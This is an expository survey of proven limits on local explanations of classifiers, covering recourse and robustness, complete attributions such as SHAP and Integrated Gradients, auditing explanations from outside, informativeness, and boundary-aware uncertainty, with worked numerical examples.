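Local explanations have some limits that remain even when software computes them exactly, and researchers have proved several of these since 2022. An explanation can also mislead because a search stopped too early or used too few samples, but better software can correct those errors. Each proof makes assumptions about how freely the classifier may behave, and these determine how far the result applies to a real network.

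### Useful directions and continuous explanations

People who receive an unwelcome decision want explanations that provide recourse, meaning that they show what to change to get a better decision. They also expect explanations to be robust, meaning that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some continuous models no attribution method can provide both recourse and robustness.

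They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it always points towards an input that the person can reach and that achieves their aim. Let T(x) be the set of inputs within a distance δ of x that give the desired outcome. Wherever T(x) is not empty, the attribution must have the form

φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some y in T(x).

Only the attribution's direction matters, and if several directions work, it may point in any of them. If no suitable input is within reach, the attribution may be anything. The definition also covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the original input and the counterfactual gives each feature a weight.

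The conflict arises even with a single feature. Suppose that x ranges from 0 to 1, that a classifier rejects people with x between 0.4 and 0.6, and that a person can change x by at most 0.15. Someone at 0.42 can be accepted only by lowering x, because the upper boundary is 0.18 away, so the attribution there must be negative. At 0.58 it must be positive. A continuous attribution would have to be zero somewhere in between, but the definition does not allow this because everyone who is rejected can change x enough to be accepted.

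The conflict depends on how much people can change x. If they can change it by only 0.05, nobody between 0.45 and 0.55 can escape rejection, and the attribution may pass through zero there. If they can change it by 0.2, everyone in the rejected range can escape by lowering x, so the attribution can be negative throughout that range.

The general theorem covers any number of features and any aim that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It assumes that for some output the aim is achievable but not yet met, and that the person can move along some line segment longer than δ. The proof constructs a one-dimensional model with this kind of conflict and places it along the segment. This shows that such models exist, but not how common they are among trained networks.

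Counterfactual explanations can also change abruptly between almost identical inputs. Suppose a classifier rejects every point inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The nearest accepted point to (0.001, 0) is (1, 0), while the nearest to (−0.001, 0) is (−1, 0), so the two explanations point in opposite directions. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and no choice among them makes the explanation continuous.

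In another example from Fokkema and colleagues, a website accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. If the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero at every pixel, although either darkening or brightening the background would help. For one rejected picture, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME all gave flat maps. None of these maps offered recourse, because changing every pixel by the same amount does not change the contrast.

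Faced with the conflict, the researchers put recourse before continuity. They also consider several ways to reduce it:

- **Accepting some jumps.** In a two-label problem, the inputs with more than one nearest exit have zero volume. But everyone close to such an input has near neighbours who get very different advice.
- **Using simple models.** If the inputs with the desired label form a closed convex set, each input has exactly one nearest point in that set, and this point moves continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet the condition, but the class regions of deep image classifiers are not convex.
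- **Describing more abstract features.** This works if the model is linear in those features.
- **Listing every direction that works.** In the one-feature example, the list would be "left" up to 0.45, "left or right" up to 0.55, and "right" beyond that. Close neighbours would then always share at least one option.

### Attributions that add up to the output

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if the weights it assigns to features add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the weight it would get if its own function were the whole model.

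Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP fixes the features one at a time at their values in the input and averages the output over typical values of the features not yet fixed. A feature's weight is the change in this average when the feature is fixed, averaged over all possible orders.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a person who sees only a complete and linear attribution may do no better than random guessing when inferring how the model responds to small changes in a feature. Suppose the person must decide whether the score rises or falls as a pixel gets brighter. If they recognise every rising model with probability at least 70 per cent, they recognise some falling models with probability at most about 30 per cent. Ignoring the attribution and answering "rising" 70 per cent of the time gives the same result.

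The theorem assumes that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the model could combine any candidate behaviour inside the neighbourhood with linear pieces outside it, as large enough ReLU networks can. The proof changes the model's output between the neighbourhood and the baseline to give the attribution any chosen value.

For example, suppose an image has a single brightness value, a classifier labels it "light" when the output is above 0.5, and the baseline is black. The table gives the outputs of two models, which are linear between the listed values.

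| Brightness | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 0.601 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.401 |

At a brightness of 0.5, a complete attribution is 0.501 − 0.2 = 0.301 for both models. The image is only 0.001 from a boundary in both models, but model A changes its label if the image gets slightly darker, and model B if it gets slightly brighter. The attribution also depends on the model's output far from the image. If model A's output for a black image were 0.9, the attribution would be −0.399, even if the model's outputs near the image stayed the same.

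The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the paper also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. The tests changed single features of test inputs by up to 10 per cent of the feature's range. Evaluating the network at 20 such values showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The paper then checked how well the attributions predicted these two results.

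SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, no method was clearly better than guessing.

Despite the image results, gradients do carry some local information, since attacks use them successfully. These attacks add up small effects over thousands of colour values, whereas the experiment tested single pixels and sampled only ten of them.

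Simply evaluating the model many times can answer some questions better than an attribution. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of a feature, and someone wants to know whether it changes by at least ε when the feature changes by up to δ. They evaluate the model at n random values in that range. If the feature has no effect, the test never raises a false alarm. If it has an effect of at least ε, the test detects it with probability

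1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give 92 per cent. For ten features together, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues say it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to get more than 90 per cent. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. At the same rate, testing all the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image together would take more than 10¹²⁰⁰ evaluations.

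### Checking explanations from outside

A company that explains its decisions might adjust the explanations to look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how much data outsiders need to detect this if they see only a random sample of inputs and the company's decision and explanation for each.

In this framework, a local explanation is a region around the input together with a simple classifier on that region. An anchor is a box on which the simple classifier always gives the same label. A gradient map implies a small ball with a linear classifier. SHAP does not fit the definition because it specifies neither a region nor a classifier. An explanation's error rate is the share of the data in its region on which the simple classifier disagrees with the real one. An auditor has to estimate what share of the explanations have an error rate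 above some tolerated level γ.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs that happen to fall inside its region. If the region contains one in a million inputs, a collection of 60,000 contains on average 0.06 of them, and finding ten takes about ten million. Write λ for the share of all inputs that the smallest region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for any auditing method there are a classifier and a set of explanations that defeat it at least a third of the time unless the amount of data is roughly proportional to 1/λ. This is true even for explanations as simple as boxes with one label. Apart from logarithmic factors, they also found a method that needs only

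1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

inputs, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in γ and ε₂ the permitted error in the auditor's answer.

The lower bound is harder to prove than it seems, because an auditor might combine weak evidence from many regions. Suppose the auditor finds one extra input in each region, and half of these inputs contradict their explanations. Every explanation may be wrong on half of its region, or half of the explanations may be entirely right and the others entirely wrong. If the tolerated error rate is 30 per cent, all the explanations are unacceptable in the first case but only half are in the second, and the auditor cannot tell the two cases apart without at least two extra inputs in the same region. The proof constructs pairs of cases that the auditor cannot tell apart without even more inputs per region.

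In high dimensions, the region where a local explanation is accurate can contain very little of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, the middle one labeled differently from the other two. A linear explanation on a ball around a point of the outer sphere either has an error rate of at least one sixth or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions, this share is about 10⁻¹⁴⁶⁵. They chose the gaps between the spheres to make the problem hard, so the figure does not apply to photographs. For those, they argue more informally that a saliency map follows the outlines of one picture so closely that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work for any other.

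An auditor who can choose the model's inputs can create points inside a region instead of waiting for data to fall there. A thousand random points are enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, however small the region is. In pixel space, though, most of these points are noisy copies of one image, so the estimate may not apply to real photographs in the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that only an auditor with fuller access to the model can overcome the problem, but leave open what kind of access is enough.

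Even someone who knows the model completely may need data to check an anchor. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data it takes to estimate the average label around each input, which is what checking an anchor requires. Someone who knows the classifier needs no data if a neighbourhood contains only one label, but if a boundary runs through it, the average depends on how common inputs are on each side, which only data can show. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the number of separate inputs whose neighbourhoods contain both labels.

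The average error rate can also hide a poor fit at the input being explained. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports a 2026 experiment in which most of the sampled points lay far from that input, where the simple model matched the real model better than it did near the input.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to verify explanations of a model that a company keeps secret. The company first commits to a fixed set of weights. For each decision, it then proves that it computed the LIME explanation correctly from those weights, without revealing them. For small networks, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds. This prevents the company from explaining a different model from the one it uses, but the explanation still has all of LIME's weaknesses.

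### Whether an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs, which is a lower standard than accuracy.

Suppose a person knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. Once they see its output at x₀, the functions that remain possible form a set F_predict. The explanation may narrow this to a smaller set F_explain. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the functions in F_explain can produce fewer combinations of outputs on a random sample of inputs than those in F_predict. The table shows results for several kinds of explanation.

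| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with a bounded gradient | functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate |
| Some input with another label | continuous or differentiable functions | functions that change at a bounded rate, if the score at that input is also given |
| Nearest input with another label | none of the classes studied | continuous or differentiable functions |
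| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |

The gradient fails for differentiable functions because it describes the model only at x₀ and arbitrarily close to it. Given any function with the right output at x₀ and any finite sample of other inputs, one can produce the required gradient by changing the function only in a neighbourhood of x₀ so small that it contains none of the sample, which leaves the outputs on the sample the same.

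Limiting the size of a function's gradient does not make the gradient at one point useful for predicting nearby outputs. Suppose the output is 0 at x = 0.5 and the slope is always between −4 and 4. The output at 0.6 is then between −0.4 and 0.4. Learning that the slope at 0.5 is 3 does not narrow this range, because the slope could change immediately afterwards. But if the function's curvature is also limited, so that the slope can change by at most 10 per unit of x, the slope is still at least 2 at 0.6, and the output there must be between 0.25 and 0.35.

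ReLU networks do not satisfy this condition, because their gradients jump at the faces of polytopes. Günther and colleagues show that knowing the gradient is stable around x₀ is also enough. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant from x₀ up to the nearest face, so knowing the distance to that face is sufficient.

A counterfactual found by an ordinary search proves only that one other input has a different label, and the inputs around it could have any labels if the function is flexible enough. If the function's score can change by at most L per unit of distance, the counterfactual's score also determines the labels of inputs near it. For example, with a score of −0.2, a boundary at zero and L = 2, every input less than 0.1 away has the counterfactual's label. Even without such a limit, a counterfactual that is provably the nearest one shows that every input closer to the original has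 the original label, but practical searches rarely come with this proof.

Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results for the gradient, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations, because the function can satisfy all of them by changing only on a tiny part of the space. The result for anchors also holds for several anchors, provided they do not overlap.

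These theorems are for tabular data, and the researchers leave image classification to future work. The theorems assume that inputs can occur throughout the space, but photographs occupy only part of it. The definition of "informative" sets a minimum requirement, so an explanation that meets it may still be useless. An uninformative explanation can still give engineers a starting point when they are looking for faults in a model and can test their guesses.

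### Uncertainty estimates based on the boundary

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) presents GPEC, a method for attaching a warning to an attribution when the nearby decision boundary is complicated.

The software first collects points on the decision boundary, using an adapted version of DeepDIG for neural networks. It then estimates the distance d along the boundary between each pair of points and gives the pair a similarity of exp(−λd), where λ is a constant. With λ = 1, two points that are 1 apart on a flat boundary have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds so that the path between them has length 3, their similarity is 0.05. The similarity of two images is a weighted average over pairs of boundary points, with the most weight on pairs that have one point near each image.

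GPEC then uses the explanations of known images to predict the explanation of a new one. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from the values at similar inputs and estimates the uncertainty of the prediction. The uncertainty is high if few similar images are available, and random variation between runs of the explanation method increases it.

Hill and colleagues proved that bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers the similarity between every two inputs, which raises the uncertainty. To test this on networks, they penalised large weights during training, which should make the boundary simpler. The average uncertainty fell from 0.236 to 0.078 on MNIST and from 0.378 to 0.063 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, it barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028. The uncertainty from an older method that ignores the boundary's shape, a Bayesian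 version of LIME, also fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the drop there may partly reflect more stable explanations in general.

The estimate depends on which boundary points the software finds, and in pixel space these may miss the part of the boundary nearest to a photograph. It also measures the shape of the boundary, not the distance to it. If the boundary is flat, moving an image straight towards it leaves the relative weights of the boundary points unchanged, so the image's closeness to the boundary does not affect its similarity to other images.

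### An image almost on the boundary

If the curvature is bounded, the gradient becomes more informative as an image approaches the boundary. Suppose the score gap of a two-class classifier has a gradient of length 3 at some image, and this gradient can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. A step of length t in any direction then reduces the score gap by at most 3t + 5t², and a step straight against the gradient reduces it by at least 3t − 5t². If these steps stay within the set of valid images, the score gap gives the following limits on the L2 boundary distance.

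| Score gap | Boundary distance at least | Boundary distance at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000333 | 0.000334 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | no limit |

The gradient determines the distance to the boundary almost exactly when the gap is 0.001, but when the gap is 0.5, the slope might flatten out before the gap closes, so there may be no boundary nearby.

Near the boundary, the form of the conflict that Fokkema and colleagues found depends on the person's aim. If the person wants a particular label, a single flat boundary causes no conflict, because the same direction leads across it for all similar images. The conflict arises when an image is equally close to two parts of the boundary that lie in different directions. In the middle of a thin region, both can be very close.

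If the aim is to reach any label other than the current one, the conflict arises at the decision boundary, even for a linear classifier. The attribution must point across the boundary from both sides, so its direction reverses there. It cannot pass through zero as it reverses, because a tie-breaking rule gives each boundary point a label too, and the other label is within reach. Gradient maps for the predicted class reverse in the same way.

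An input's nearest counterfactual guarantees the label only within a ball around the input that reaches as far as the counterfactual. The explanation counts as informative however small this ball is, as long as other inputs could fall inside it. But in 3,072 dimensions, halving the radius divides the volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. If an image is a millionth from the boundary, the guarantee is therefore unlikely to cover any other photograph, and an outside auditor could not expect to find one to check it with.

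### Whether trained networks escape the theorems

Several of the proofs use a model whose function bends sharply wherever the argument requires it. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so explanations of them might work much better than the theorems suggest.

Worst-case results can be far too pessimistic. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives a guarantee for local linear models with a few features that would require about 10¹¹ samples on a standard census dataset, but about 1,000 were enough in practice. Image networks also show signs of simple structure. The boundary near photographs is flat in most directions, and in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, moving in the gradient's direction reached the boundary by nearly the shortest route, on average.

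In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, local explanations did no better than guessing at the behavior of ordinary convolutional networks with good accuracy. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient at an image describes a network poorly even a short distance from that image. Adversarial examples also show that training leaves much of a network's behavior unconstrained very close to ordinary images, and the proofs rely on the same kind of missing constraint.

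Even if a network is simple enough for a local explanation to be informative, the person who receives the explanation has to know that it is. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing explanations with information about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. The networks of Leino and colleagues have such a limit, so a counterfactual's score gap can be used to calculate a distance within which every image is guaranteed to get the same label as the counterfactual.

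The limits that researchers can prove for standard image networks are usually too loose to support such conclusions. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training brings gradient maps closer to the normals of nearby boundaries, but this training does not by itself provide a proven limit for the explanation.
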